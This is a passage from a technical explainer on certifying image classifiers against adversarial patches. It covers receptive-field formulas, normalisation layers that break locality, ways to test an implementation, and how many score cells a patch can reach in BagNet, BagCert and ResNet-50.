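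Dilation or a stride larger than the kernel can leave holes in a receptive field. For example, a 1×1 kernel with stride 3 skips two of every three values. The formula measures the field from edge to edge, including any holes. Including them can only overstate what a patch can affect, so a certificate that uses the formula remains valid.

Most modern networks also have branches. A residual block has two routes from input to output, one through the convolutions and one around them, so ResNet-50's 16 blocks give 2^16 = 65,536 routes in total. Each route has its own field, and the cell depends on all of them. Araujo and colleagues call a network aligned when all its routes have the same total stride and, for every cell, their fields share the same centre. The receptive field of an aligned network is the largest field among its routes. Their software visits each layer once, starting at the output,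 and keeps the widest field it has found, so it doesn't need to follow each route separately.

In an unaligned network, this rule can give too small an answer. Araujo and colleagues' example adds the outputs of two branches. Branch A has one convolution with a kernel size of 5, a stride of 2 and two zeros of padding on the left. Branch B has two convolutions, each with a kernel size of 3, a stride of 1 and no padding.

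| Cell | Branch A covers | Branch B covers | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 to 2 | 0 to 4 | −2 to 4 |
| 1 | 0 to 4 | 1 to 5 | 0 to 5 |
| 2 | 2 to 6 | 2 to 6 | 2 to 6 |

Each branch has a field of 5 pixels, but cell 1 depends on 6. Taking the larger of the two fields gives 5, and a certificate based on that number could fail when the patch covers the missing pixel. For a misaligned network, the safe method is to compute u and v along every route, then take the smallest u and the largest v for each cell.

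Some blocks in BagCert's CIFAR-10 network have two parallel paths. One applies a 3×3 convolution followed by a 1×1 convolution, and the other applies them in reverse order. With stride 1 and equal padding, both paths cover the same pixels.

### Operations that remove the limit

These calculations all assume that every layer is local. If one layer computes something from the whole feature map and applies it at every position, the receptive field becomes the whole image, however small the kernels are.

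Normalisation layers are the easiest to overlook, because they have few weights and no kernel. They subtract a mean from each feature and divide by a standard deviation, and their effect on the field depends on which numbers go into those two statistics. Take the feature map 0, 5, 5, 0, 0, which the edge-detecting kernel −1, 0, 1 produced from the row 1, 1, 1, 6, 6, 6, 6. Its mean is 2 and its standard deviation is 2.45, so instance normalisation turns it into

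−0.82, 1.22, 1.22, −0.82, −0.82.

Suppose an attacker changes the last pixel from 6 to 100. The convolution confines the damage to the last output, which becomes 94. But the mean of the map is now 20.8 and its standard deviation 36.7, and normalisation gives

−0.57, −0.43, −0.43, −0.57, 2.00.

The two values that marked the edge have changed from positive to negative. If the next step replaces negative values with zero, the edge disappears from the feature map, even though the attacker changed none of the pixels that produced it.

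*Group Normalization* (Wu and He, 2018) sets out what each common normalization method averages over. The comparison below also includes methods that work only across channels.

| Method | What the mean and standard deviation come from | Does the limit survive? |
|---|---|---|
| Batch normalisation in training | One channel, all positions, all images in the batch | No |
| Batch normalisation at inference | Fixed numbers saved from training | Yes |
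| Instance normalisation | One channel, all positions | No |
| Group normalisation | A group of channels, all positions | No |
| Layer normalisation, as Wu and He define it | All channels, all positions | No |
| Channel or positional normalisation | All channels, one position | Yes |

At inference, when the trained network is in use, batch normalisation only multiplies each channel by one constant and adds another. In the example, a saved mean of 2 and a saved standard deviation of 2.45 would leave the first four outputs unchanged. Software libraries use a setting to switch between training and inference modes, and if someone forgets to change it, the limit no longer holds and no error message appears. In training mode, a patch in one image can also alter the scores of other images in the same batch.

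Normalisation across channels is local in both modes. *High-Fidelity Generative Image Compression* (2020) gives the mean for row h and column w as μ_hw = (1/C) Σ_c f_chw, where f_chw is the feature in channel c at that position and C is the number of channels. The formula uses only features from that position. In *Positional Normalization* (2019), Li, Wu and colleagues introduced a method of this kind for networks that generate images.

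The name "layer normalisation" is ambiguous. In Wu and He's definition it averages over positions, but in transformers it normally normalises each position separately. To know whether a network with this layer is local, one has to check which axes the code averages over.

Group normalisation breaks the receptive field limit, but it can be more accurate than batch normalisation when training batches are small. Wu and He trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet with 32 images per graphics processor. The error was 23.6% with batch normalisation, 24.1% with group normalisation, 25.3% with layer normalisation and 28.4% with instance normalisation. With only two images per processor, batch normalisation's error rose to 34.7%, while group normalisation's stayed at 24.1%. Someone who trains on large images and has memory for only a few at a time might well choose group normalisation without noticing that it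 removes the limit.

Networks can learn to use this connection. In *Spooky Action at a Distance*, Pfrommer, Ma and colleagues (2025) gave a convolutional network rows of 600 random numbers and trained it to output each number's position in the row. The network had 32 layers with kernels of size 5, so its convolutions let each output depend on at most 64 numbers to either side. Without normalisation, the network could locate positions near the two ends, where the zero padding was within range, but output the middle of the row everywhere else. With instance normalisation, it located positions along the entire row, though individual outputs varied.

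Pfrommer and colleagues think that if two positions have overlapping fields, each one's contribution to the shared mean and standard deviation can be identified at the other, so information can pass along in several hops. They tested part of this by running one network on two separate sequences connected only through a normalisation layer. The network had to output −1 for one sequence and 1 for the other. It succeeded only when the end of the first sequence matched the start of the second for about half their length.

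Batch normalisation also carried information in tests on rows of 250 numbers in batches of four. Using saved statistics at inference instead of the batch's own stopped this. Pfrommer and colleagues also examined a robot-planning model whose designers relied on a limited receptive field to join pieces of different trajectories. The model contains group normalisation layers, which can carry information past that limit.

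For a certificate, it makes no difference whether training has produced such a scheme. An attacker only needs the connection to exist.

Other layers are designed to connect distant positions. In *Squeeze-and-Excitation Networks*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2017) introduced a block that gives each position access to information from outside its local field. The block averages every feature map over all positions and feeds the averages through two small dense layers. These layers produce one weight between 0 and 1 for each map, and the block multiplies the whole map by that weight. A patch that changes the average can therefore strengthen or weaken a feature everywhere in the image. *Affine Self Convolution* (2019) describes the block as enlarging the receptive field "maximally". The block adds only 0.26% to the arithmetic in ResNet-50, and designers can insert it into almost any convolutional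 network.

ConvNeXt V2, a more recent convolutional network, has a similar connection in a layer called global response normalisation. *CoAtNeXt* (2025) explains that this layer computes one number for each channel, the square root of the sum of the squared values across its entire map, and uses these numbers to rescale the features. A score can therefore depend on the whole image even in a network that consists mainly of convolutions.

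Attention across the whole image also lets any patch affect every score. Each position takes a weighted average of information from all positions, and softmax makes the weights add up to 1, so a patch can change both the information from its own positions and the weights given to the others. Attention within small, fixed groups of positions still limits how much of the image can affect one score.

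Normalising over a small neighbourhood widens the receptive field as a convolution kernel of the same size would, but the field remains limited. A method with "local" in its name can still use the whole image. *Local Context Normalization* (2019) describes an older scheme with a 9×9 window that also uses a constant equal to the average of all the local standard deviations. If the network recomputes this constant for each image, every output depends on every pixel.

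The same problem can arise before the image reaches the network. Subtracting the image's own mean lets a patch change every pixel, whereas subtracting a fixed mean for the whole dataset does not. Stretching the contrast so that the darkest pixel becomes 0 and the brightest becomes 1 lets one very bright pixel in the patch darken the rest of the picture. A camera's automatic exposure has much the same effect when there is a bright sticker in the scene. Resizing is local but blends neighbouring pixels, so a patch in the original photograph can spread slightly beyond its outline. Researchers normally avoid this by placing the patch after resizing and cropping, as Metzen and Yatsura do.

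Circular padding continues the image from the opposite edge, so a score near one edge can also depend on pixels near the other. With circular padding, BagCert's first cell would depend on pixels 216 to 223 as well as 0 to 8. Zero padding does not add this dependence.

### Checking an implementation

A receptive field calculated on paper applies to the network as designed. The program may differ from that design because of a wrong stride, a forgotten setting or a layer that a library added by default, so it is worth testing the program itself.

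The simplest way to test the limit is to pick a cell, compute its receptive field, replace every pixel outside the field with random values, and compare the cell's score before and after. If the score changes by more than rounding error, the limit does not hold. Repeating the calculation at higher numerical precision helps distinguish rounding error from a real dependence on outside pixels, because only rounding error shrinks. Testing each of BagCert's 56 × 56 cells once takes 3,136 runs. BagCert certifies 50,000 images in about seven minutes, so at that speed the complete test would take roughly half a minute.

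If the score stays the same, the conclusion is weaker, because the change may have had no effect only on that image or with those weights. In the seven-pixel row, for example, the kernel's middle weight of zero hid one dependency. Metzen and Yatsura avoid this problem by defining a patch's reach as every cell that could change for some image, some patch content and some setting of the weights. A tester can come closer to this definition by giving a copy of the network positive weights and a positive input, so that contributions cannot cancel and negative values never occur.

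Derivatives have the same weakness. A nonzero derivative of a cell's score with respect to a distant pixel disproves the limit, but a zero derivative may hold only for the image tested. *Sparser, Better, Faster, Stronger* (Hill and Dalle, 2025) distinguishes local patterns of dependence, which apply at one input, from global patterns, which apply at all inputs. For example, the maximum of 7 and 3 has a zero derivative with respect to the second number, although raising that number above 7 would change the maximum. Max pooling and replacing negative values with zero can hide dependencies in this way throughout a network.

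*NaN-Propagation* (Sharpe, 2025) avoids many of these accidental zeros by feeding in NaN ("not a number"), the special value computers use for undefined results. Almost any arithmetic that involves NaN gives NaN again. Even zero times NaN is NaN, so a connection can be detected even when its weight is zero. Sharpe tried the method on a program that computes the weight of an aircraft wing from 38 inputs, and found dozens of dependencies that small changes to the inputs had missed.

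To check a cell, one can set all the pixels outside its receptive field to NaN and see whether its score is still a number. Instance normalisation, squeeze-and-excitation and global attention all fail this test, because an average that includes NaN is NaN. The test can also raise a false alarm, because some programs compute convolutions by mixing values from many positions and later cancelling the unwanted terms. This cancellation works for ordinary numbers, but NaN − NaN is NaN.

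The more dangerous error is a NaN that disappears. The test x > 0 is false when x is NaN, so a program that returns x if x > 0 and zero otherwise turns NaN into an ordinary zero and hides the dependency. BagCert's last step compares each score with zero and outputs 0 or 1, so a tester should read the scores before that step. It also helps to confirm that a NaN inside the receptive field reaches the cell. If it doesn't, some layer is probably discarding it, and a test that finds no NaN from the pixels outside the field is weak evidence that those pixels can't affect the score.

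A single run cannot reveal a dependency in code that did not execute. In Sharpe's wing program, one input determines whether the wing has a supporting strut, and the dependencies change with that choice. An image classifier might adjust the contrast only when a picture is very dark. A test on bright pictures would never reach that step, but an attacker could trigger it with a black patch. Sharpe notes that an input can matter only within a range of values so small that sampling will almost never find it.

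Hill and Dalle track dependencies instead of values. Their software labels each number with the set of inputs it may depend on, and when an operation combines two numbers, it merges their sets. For the seven-pixel row, the first layer's outputs have the sets {1, 2, 3}, {2, 3, 4} and so on. After a second layer with a kernel of 3, the first output has {1, 2, 3, 4, 5}, which agrees with the formula. In global mode, the software treats a maximum as depending on both its arguments, so the result doesn't depend on which image is used.

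Some of these sets are too large because the software ignores cancellations such as x − x. This rules out some certificates, but those that remain are valid. A missing dependency could make a certificate false, so the global method stops with an error when it reaches an ordinary branch that depends on a value. Following only one side of the branch could leave a dependency out.

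## How many scores can one patch change?

Hill and Dalle's dependency sets can also be read in reverse to find which outputs a given pixel can change. In the seven-pixel row, two layers with kernels of size 3 produce three outputs, which depend on pixels 1 to 5, 2 to 6 and 3 to 7. Pixel 1 appears only in the first set, pixel 2 in the first two, and pixel 4 in all three, so changing pixel 4 can alter every output. A defence against patches needs this reversed list because the attacker chooses which pixels to change, and the defender has to know which cells of the score grid may then be wrong.

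### From pixels to cells

Le and Borji call the set of outputs that an input feeds into its "projective field". In a single layer with kernel size k and stride s, the projective field of one pixel is k/s outputs wide, rounded down or up depending on where the pixel lies. With a kernel of size 5 and a stride of 2, a pixel lies under two or three kernel positions along each axis, so it can affect 4, 6 or 9 outputs. If the stride divides the kernel size exactly, all pixels away from the border affect the same number of outputs. Le and Borji were unsure whether the unevenness causes any practical problem, but a certificate has to account for it because an attacker can pick the pixels that affect the most outputs.

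In *Efficient Certified Defenses Against Patch Attacks on Image Classifiers*, Metzen and Yatsura define the corresponding set for a whole patch and a whole network, and call it the output dependency map. For a patch that covers the region l of the image, it is

R(l) = {(i, j) : f_θ(x with z at l)_ij ≠ f_θ(x)_ij for some x, θ and z},

where x is an image, θ the network's weights, z the content of the patch, and f_θ(x)_ij the scores in cell (i, j). Since the definition covers every image, all weights and any patch content, R(l) depends only on the network's design and the patch's location. A defender can compute it once and use it for every image, even after retraining the network.

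Metzen and Yatsura give an example with a row of pixels and three layers whose kernel sizes are 3, 1 and 3. The receptive field is 5 pixels wide. An attacker who controls only the first pixel can change three cells, because the other two cells whose receptive fields would include that pixel would lie beyond the edge. An attacker who controls one pixel in the middle of a longer row could change five cells.

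If the patch is a rectangle and the kernels line up with the pixel grid, R(l) is also a rectangle. Its total number of cells is the number along its height times the number along its width.

### Deriving the window size

Take one row of pixels, with a patch that starts at pixel t and ends at t + p − 1. A cell whose field starts at pixel c ends at c + r − 1, where r is the receptive field computed from the kernels and strides. The patch and the field overlap if the field starts no later than the patch's last pixel and ends no earlier than its first:

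c ≤ t + p − 1 and c + r − 1 ≥ t.

So c must lie between t − r + 1 and t + p − 1, a run of p + r − 1 consecutive pixels. The fields start s pixels apart, where s is now the total stride. The largest number of starts that fit into the run is

w = ⌈(p + r − 1)/s⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. This is the side of the affected window, the block of cells that the patch can change.

BagNet-17, for example, has r = 17 and s = 8, and its fields start at pixels 0, 8, 16 and so on. A 32-pixel patch on pixels 100 to 131 overlaps every field that starts between pixels 84 and 131. There are six such fields, starting at 88, 96, 104, 112, 120 and 128, which agrees with 48/8 = 6.

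In PatchGuard, Xiang and colleagues derive the same formula by asking how long a patch can be if it touches only n fields. The longest such patch starts on the last pixel of one field and stops just before the field n places along, so p = ns − r + 1. If the fields are 3 pixels wide and start 4 pixels apart, a patch that touches two can be 6 pixels long, and a seventh pixel would touch a third field. Solving for n and rounding up gives w.

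Away from the borders, the actual count is either w or w − 1. If s divides p + r − 1 exactly, as it does for BagNet-17 and a 32-pixel patch, the count is always w. For a 22-pixel patch, (p + r − 1)/s is 38/8 = 4.75, so the patch reaches five cells in a grid row from six of every eight starting positions and four from the other two. For example, it reaches four cells when it covers pixels 97 to 118, and five when it is moved two pixels to the right. Since the attacker chooses the position, a certificate that uses a single number for the whole image has to use w.

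The formula works at any layer if r and s describe the network up to that layer. *PATCHCURE* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) applies it partway through a network, to convert the patch's region of the image into a region of the feature map, and removes the damage there. But the derivation assumes evenly spaced receptive fields, which attention within fixed groups does not produce. One of the paper's networks divides the image into tokens, squares of 16×16 pixels, and lets information pass only within groups of 2×2 tokens. Both tokens in a row of a group therefore depend on the same 32-pixel-wide region. With r = 32 and s = 16, the formula gives w = 3 for a 2-pixel patch, but a patch that straddles the boundary between two groups affects four tokens in a row. Using s = 32 to count whole groups gives the correct total, because the patch touches two groups and each has two tokens in the row.

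### A 2% patch on different networks

The table gives the largest number of cells that a 32×32 patch can change in a 224×224 image. The BagCert row is for the smallest ImageNet model.

| Network | r | s | Cells in the grid | p + r − 1 | Cells within reach | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-9 | 9 | 8 | 27×27 | 40 | 5×5 = 25 | 3.4% |
| BagNet-17 | 17 | 8 | 26×26 | 48 | 6×6 = 36 | 5.3% |
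| BagNet-33 | 33 | 8 | 24×24 | 64 | 8×8 = 64 | 11.1% |
| BagCert | 17 | 4 | 56×56 | 48 | 12×12 = 144 | 4.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 483 | 32 | 7×7 | 514 | 7×7 = 49 | 100% |

The side length of a BagNet grid is (224 − r)/8 + 1, rounded down, which is the standard formula for a convolution's output without padding. This gives 26 for BagNet-17, or 22 when the image is 192 pixels wide instead of 224. Both match the grid sizes that Xiang and colleagues give in PatchGuard.

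For ResNet-50 the formula gives w = 17, but the grid has only seven cells on a side. The patch also reaches all 49 cells of the PyTorch version, because it is wider than the ten pixels that the first cell misses.

BagNet-33's share is more than three times BagNet-9's, for two reasons. Its receptive fields are wider, so more of them overlap the patch. They also fit in fewer positions within the image, so its grid has 576 cells instead of 729.

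On CIFAR-10, Xiang and colleagues enlarge each image from 32 to 192 pixels a side before it enters BagNet-17. A 5×5 patch then corresponds to 30×30 pixels and can reach 6×6 of the 22×22 cells, or 7.4%. This count assumes the attacker applies the patch after the enlargement. A 5×5 change made before it would spread over 48×48 pixels, because their bicubic interpolation computes each new pixel from a 4×4 block of old ones, and could reach 8×8 cells, or 13.2%.

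### Patches near the border

A patch near the border reaches fewer cells because some of the receptive fields that would overlap it don't exist. In the top left corner, a 32×32 patch reaches only 4×4 = 16 cells of BagNet-17. It reaches the full 36 from 168 of the 193 possible starting positions in each direction. Both the horizontal and vertical positions must qualify, so this covers about 76% of all placements.

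BagNet-17's last field in each row covers pixels 200 to 216. No field covers the remaining seven pixels, so an attacker who can change only the bottom seven rows of the image cannot affect the prediction. The same is true of BagNet-9 and BagNet-33.

Padding adds cells whose receptive fields extend past the edge of the image, so a patch in a corner can affect more cells than it could without padding. In BagCert's network, a corner patch reaches 10×10 = 100 cells, compared with 144 for a patch in the middle. The border matters even more in VGG-16, whose last feature map has 7×7 positions. With the receptive field and padding listed in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, a 32×32 patch in the centre reaches all 49 positions, but one in a corner reaches only 16.

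A certificate can use these lower counts if it checks each location l with its own R(l). If it uses one limit for all locations, it must take the largest R(l), which Metzen and Yatsura call R^max.

### Stride changes the count more than the share

BagCert's network and BagNet-17 have the same receptive field, yet the patch can change 144 cells in BagCert's network and only 36 in BagNet-17. A smaller stride increases both the number of cells the patch can change and the number it can't. The next table varies only the stride, keeping BagNet-17's 17-pixel receptive field and lack of padding.

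| Total stride | Cells in the grid | Cells within reach | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 208×208 | 48×48 = 2,304 | 5.3% |
| 4 | 52×52 | 12×12 = 144 | 5.3% |
| 8 | 26×26 | 6×6 = 36 | 5.3% |
| 16 | 13×13 | 3×3 = 9 | 5.3% |
| 32 | 7×7 | 2×2 = 4 | 8.2% |

BagCert's slightly lower share of 4.6% therefore comes from its padding, which enlarges the grid from 52×52 to 56×56, not from its finer stride. The share rises at a stride of 32 because of rounding. The patch reaches 1.5 cells in each direction on average, but the attacker can choose a position where it reaches two.

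These shares explain why Metzen and Yatsura treat stride mainly as a matter of how much computation the network needs. A designer who wants a patch to affect a smaller share of the grid has to reduce the receptive field.

### Long patches

For a patch of a×b pixels, the formula applies to each side separately. Ignoring rounding and borders, the number of cells within reach is

(a + r − 1)(b + r − 1)/s² = [ab + (r − 1)(a + b) + (r − 1)²]/s².

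If the area ab is fixed, only the sum a + b can vary, and it is smallest for a square. Among rectangles of equal area, a square patch therefore gives the attacker the fewest cells. An 8×128 patch has the same area as a 32×32 one but reaches 3×18 = 54 cells of BagNet-17 instead of 36. A line one pixel thick and 185 pixels long covers under 0.4% of the image, yet it can reach all 26 columns of the grid and three of its rows, or 78 cells.

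Xiang and colleagues tested nine rectangular patch shapes on BagNet-17, each with 2,112 to 2,304 pixels. They concluded that certified accuracy depends mostly on the number of pixels, not the shape. But by the formula, seven of the nine shapes reach almost the same number of cells, between 63 and 66, so the test could hardly have shown a large effect of shape. Only the longest shape, 16×144, reaches clearly more, with 80. In one orientation it gave the lowest certified accuracy on ImageNet, 11.7% compared with 14.2% for the square. Turned by 90 degrees, it gave 13.7%, within the range of the other shapes. The cell count is the same in both orientations, so the content of the photographs must also affect certified accuracy.

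The differences are larger on CIFAR-10, where Metzen and Yatsura tested patches with an area of 24 pixels. Their BagCert model with a 7-pixel field has a stride of 1 and a 32×32 grid of scores. A 4×6 patch reaches 10×12 = 120 of the 1,024 cells, while a 1×24 patch reaches 7×30 = 210. The model certified at least 40% of the test images against each shape, compared with 60% against a 5×5 patch. A defence that votes over vertical bands of the image certified close to 0% of images against wide, flat patches, which cross nearly all the bands.

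If a patch is not rectangular, such as a round sticker, the number of scores that the smallest rectangle enclosing it could change is an upper limit for the patch.

### Several patches

Splitting a patch also increases its reach, because each piece overlaps fields that extend beyond its own edges. Two 22×22 patches have a combined area of 968 pixels, slightly less than one 32×32 patch. Each can reach 5×5 cells of BagNet-17, so together they can reach 50. Four 16×16 patches can reach 64. If the attacker divides one square patch of side p into m equal squares and spreads them out, the total is about

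(p + √m · (r − 1))²/s²

cells, as long as no cell overlaps two of the pieces. The number of pieces multiplies only the term that contains the receptive field, so splitting helps the attacker most against networks with wide fields.

The counts for two patches add up if the patches lie more than r pixels apart, the same condition that Brendel and Bethge give for additive logits. When the patches are closer together, some cells' receptive fields overlap both, so adding the counts would include those cells twice.

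PatchGuard handles several patches most simply by drawing one rectangle around all of them and applying the formula to that rectangle. This works well if the patches are close together. Two 22×22 patches side by side with a 16-pixel gap fit into a 22×60 rectangle, which reaches 5×10 = 50 cells, the same as the two patches counted separately. With a 100-pixel gap, the rectangle grows to 22×144 and reaches 100 cells, though the patches still reach no more than 50. If the patches are in opposite corners, the rectangle covers the whole image and the limit is useless.

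The limit on a patch's reach depends on the patch being in one piece at least as much as on its area. An attacker who can change separate pixels needs only 81, or 0.16% of the image, to reach all 676 cells of BagNet-17, while a single 32×32 patch with more than twelve times as many pixels reaches 36. A pixel whose row and column numbers are both multiples of 8 can lie within the fields of a 3×3 block of cells, so placing such pixels 24 apart, nine across and nine down, puts at least one in the field of every cell.

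### Small patches

Making a patch smaller reduces its reach much less than its area.

| Patch | BagNet-9 | BagNet-17 | BagNet-33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1×1 | 4 | 9 | 25 |
| 8×8 | 4 | 9 | 25 |
| 16×16 | 9 | 16 | 36 |
| 32×32 | 25 | 36 | 64 |
| 64×64 | 81 | 100 | 144 |

These are maximum counts, and most single pixels reach fewer cells. Away from the image borders, one pixel in 64 reaches nine cells of BagNet-17, 14 in 64 reach six, and the other 49 reach four. An 8×8 patch away from the borders always reaches nine.

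Shrinking a patch from 32×32 pixels to a single pixel reduces its area by a factor of 1,024, but the maximum number of scores it can change falls by a factor of only about six for BagNet-9, four for BagNet-17 and two and a half for BagNet-33. The formula depends on the sum of the patch size and the receptive field size, so shrinking the smaller of the two makes little difference. With ResNet-50's 483-pixel field, the sum p + r − 1 falls only from 514 to 483. On an image large enough to avoid the limit of seven cells a side, a 32×32 patch could affect up to 17×17 cells and a single pixel up to 16×16.

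For the same reason, taking 16 pixels off the receptive field reduces the count as much as taking 16 pixels off the patch. A 16×16 patch on BagNet-33 and a 32×32 patch on BagNet-17 can each reach 36 cells. The defender can choose the receptive field when designing the network but cannot control the patch size.

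## Does a patch really influence everything in its reach?

The affected window w includes every cell whose receptive field overlaps the patch, even by a single corner pixel. But cells usually respond far more to pixels near the centre of their fields, so the effective receptive field, the part with most of the influence on average, is often only a fraction of the whole. If a defender could safely ignore the rest, w would be smaller, and it might be possible to certify accurate networks with wide fields. However, researchers measure that average on ordinary images, and an attacker can put anything in the patch.

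### Counting paths

Take two convolutions with kernels of size 3 and a stride of 1. Each output cell draws on three values in the layer below, and each of those draws on three pixels. Nine paths therefore lead from five pixels to the cell, and the number from each pixel is

1, 2, 3, 2, 1.

A third layer gives 27 paths from seven pixels, in the pattern 1, 3, 6, 7, 6, 3, 1. PatchGuard, by Xiang and colleagues, uses this count to explain why a patch at the centre of a field can affect the cell more than one at the edge, and notes that the gap grows exponentially with depth. After 24 layers, the field is 49 pixels wide and the centre pixel has about 28 billion paths, while each end pixel still has one.

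If every weight is 1 and nothing else happens between the layers, raising a pixel by 1 raises the output by that pixel's path count. Real weights differ, and contributions along different paths can cancel. In the seven-pixel row, applying the kernels −1, 0, 1 and 1, 1, 1 in turn multiplies the five pixels under a cell by −1, −1, 0, 1 and 1. The centre pixel has no influence on the cell even though it has the most paths, and the two end pixels have as much influence as any other.

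### The Gaussian shape

Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, analyzed how much each pixel influences the output of a typical deep network. They measured influence by the derivative of the output with respect to the pixel, which is the rate at which the output changes when the pixel changes very slightly.

With equal weights, the path counts after n layers are the coefficients of (1 + z + z²)ⁿ. Divided by their total, 3ⁿ, they are also the probabilities of the possible sums of n random steps of −1, 0 or 1. By the central limit theorem, such a sum approaches a Gaussian, or bell curve, as n grows. For kernels of size k, its standard deviation is

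√(n(k² − 1)/12).

The full receptive field is n(k − 1) + 1 pixels wide, so it grows in proportion to n, while the bell curve widens only with √n. The effective field therefore becomes a smaller and smaller share of the whole, shrinking as 1/√n. These are the values for a few stacks of layers:

| Layers | Kernel size | Receptive field in pixels | Standard deviation in pixels | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
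| 24 | 3 | 49 | 4.0 | 8% |
| 96 | 3 | 193 | 8.0 | 4% |
| 60 | 3 | 121 | 6.3 | 5% |
| 4 | 31 | 121 | 17.9 | 15% |

In the 24-layer stack, the central 17×17 pixels make up 12% of the field's area but have more than nine tenths of the paths.

Random weights with a mean of zero give an average derivative of zero, because positive and negative values cancel. Luo and colleagues showed that the variance of the derivative then follows the same bell shape. To include the step that replaces negative values with zero, they had to assume its effect is independent of the weights, which isn't strictly true. Their simulations still came close to the theory. The effective field grew as the number of layers to the power 0.56, against a predicted 0.5, and its share of the full field shrank as the number of layers to the power −0.43, against a predicted −0.5.

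Strides and dilation widen the effective field considerably. Skip connections, the routes around the convolutions in a residual block, shrink it because information on these routes doesn't spread sideways. *Context-Guided Semantic Alignment for Feature Fusion Networks* (2026) measured ResNet-50 on 5,000 photographs and found that the effective field grew from one stage to the next roughly in line with the stride.

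Training also changes the effective field. Luo and colleagues trained a residual network on street scenes from the CamVid dataset. Its receptive field was 505 pixels wide, but its effective field was only about 100 pixels in diameter before training and about 150 afterwards. In a CIFAR-10 classifier with a 74-pixel receptive field, the effective field also grew, but it still didn't fill the 32-pixel image after training. Luo and colleagues saw such small effective fields as a defect, because recognising large objects requires using large areas of the image. They tried starting with smaller weights at the centre of each kernel, which sped up training by 30% in a few cases but often made little difference.

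### Large kernels and transformers

The stacks in the last two rows of the table have the same receptive field, but the one with large kernels has an effective field nearly three times as wide. Building on this, *Scaling Up Your Kernels to 31x31* (2022) introduced RepLKNet, with kernels up to 31×31, and found that its effective fields are larger than those of ResNet-101 and ResNet-152. *Convolutional Networks with Oriented 1D Kernels* (2023) reports that influence still clusters around the centre in ConvNeXt, a convolutional network with smaller kernels.

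Training can widen a network's effective field without changing its architecture. *Are Large Kernels Better Teachers than Transformers for ConvNets?* (2023) trained small-kernel networks to imitate large-kernel ones, and the small-kernel networks gained some of the wider field.

In a vision transformer with global attention, every position can draw on the whole image from the first attention layer. But *Understanding Gaussian Attention Bias of Vision Transformers Using Effective Receptive Fields* (2023) found that each position depended mainly on its own patch and only slightly on the others. Larger models had wider effective fields, but only after training. *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds* (2026) found that the field widened from layer to layer in trained transformers but hardly at all in untrained ones. *VisionHOPE* (2026) averaged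 the influence over 50,000 ImageNet images and found that in DeiT-S, a small transformer, it was still concentrated around the centre partway through the network.

The effective field depends on the weights, the layer and the images, so someone who retrains a network has to measure it again. Retraining doesn't change the receptive field r, which depends only on the network's design.

### Why a certificate can't rest on it

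A derivative measures the effect of very small changes, but a patch can change a pixel from black to white. Suppose one unit in a network computes max(0, e − 0.8), where e is the brightness of a pixel at the edge of the receptive field, and a later layer multiplies the result by 50. If e stays below 0.8 in every test photograph, the derivative is always zero, and averaging over more photographs won't reveal the pixel's influence. But an attacker who sets e to 1 raises the score by 10.

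Small influences also add up. A 32×32 patch contains 3,072 numbers. If each has a derivative of only 0.01, and the attacker changes each number by 0.5 in the harmful direction, the score changes by about 15, assuming the derivatives stay constant. The boundary of the effective field is also a convention. In their simulations, Luo and colleagues counted a pixel as inside if its influence was more than about 4.6% of the centre's. If influence follows a perfect two-dimensional bell curve, the pixels outside that boundary still have about 4.6% of the total influence.

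Averaging over images also hides a risk. A certificate applies to a single image, and a cell's scores may not depend on the edges of its receptive field in most photographs but depend on them in a few. Xiang and colleagues mention the weak influence at the edges in a footnote, but their formula for w uses the full receptive field.

### What would be sound

A defender could still use weak influence by proving a limit on it. For each cell and patch location, the defender would bound how much any patch content could reduce the true class's lead over each rival. A cell that the patch can barely affect would then be assigned a small reduction instead of being treated as completely lost. If the network averages its cells and the true class stays ahead of every rival after all these reductions, at every patch location, the image has a certificate.

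Interval bound propagation is one way to compute such limits. It replaces each unknown number with a range and passes the ranges through the network. Take the row 1, 1, 1, 6, 6, 6, 6 again, and let the attacker set the fourth pixel to anything from 0 to 10. The kernel −1, 0, 1 gives

0, [−1, 9], 5, [−4, 6], 0,

and summing each group of three neighbours gives

[4, 14], [0, 20], [1, 11].

These ranges include every value the scores could take, so a proof based on them is valid. But the middle range is far too wide. The fourth pixel's contributions to the middle score cancel, so that score is always 10, whatever the attacker does. The method misses this because it treats the two uncertain numbers as if they could vary independently, when both come from the same pixel.

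This looseness, the method's main drawback, builds up from layer to layer. In a deep network with ordinary training, the ranges soon become too wide to prove anything. The designer has to train the network to keep them narrow, which restricts what it can learn. Xiang and colleagues note that Chiang and colleagues built the first certified patch defence on this method.

Computing the ranges also takes more work, because each pass carries two numbers instead of one, and a 32×32 patch has 37,249 possible locations in a 224×224 image. Checking larger regions would take fewer passes. A 39×39 region contains 64 placements of the patch, so 625 regions cover every location, but the ranges widen because the attacker is then treated as controlling about 50% more pixels.

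Recent tools for checking individual outputs mostly assume a weaker attacker. *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (2025) labels each pixel of a segmentation as robust, not robust or unknown. In its tests on street scenes, the attacker could change 1% or 6% of the pixels, but only by at most 5/255, or about 2% of the brightness range.

### ResNet-50 under a 3% patch

Xiang and colleagues' 2020 attack, which defeated ResNet-50 on almost every ImageNet picture, also shows how many of the cells within its reach a patch changes. They used 500 optimisation steps at each location and ran the same attack on the whole test sets of ImageNette and CIFAR-10. Then they checked which class scored highest in each cell.

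| | ImageNet | ImageNette | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cells wrong before the attack | 59.9% | 15.3% | 27.0% |
| Cells wrong after the attack | 84.4% | 56.4% | 67.0% |
| Increase in percentage points | 24.5 | 41.1 | 40.0 |
| Images wrong after the attack | 99.9% | 99.1% | 95.5% |

On ImageNette, 43.6% of all cells still gave the correct class after the attack, yet the network misclassified almost every image. Xiang and colleagues plotted the cells' scores for the true class and the attacker's class, and found that the patch had produced extremely large values for the attacker's class. This explains the errors, because a few such cells can outweigh all the others in an average. If "cat" scores 5 points higher than "dog" in 40 cells, and "dog" scores 25 points higher than "cat" in the other nine, "dog" has the higher average because its leads total 225 points and those of "cat" total 200.

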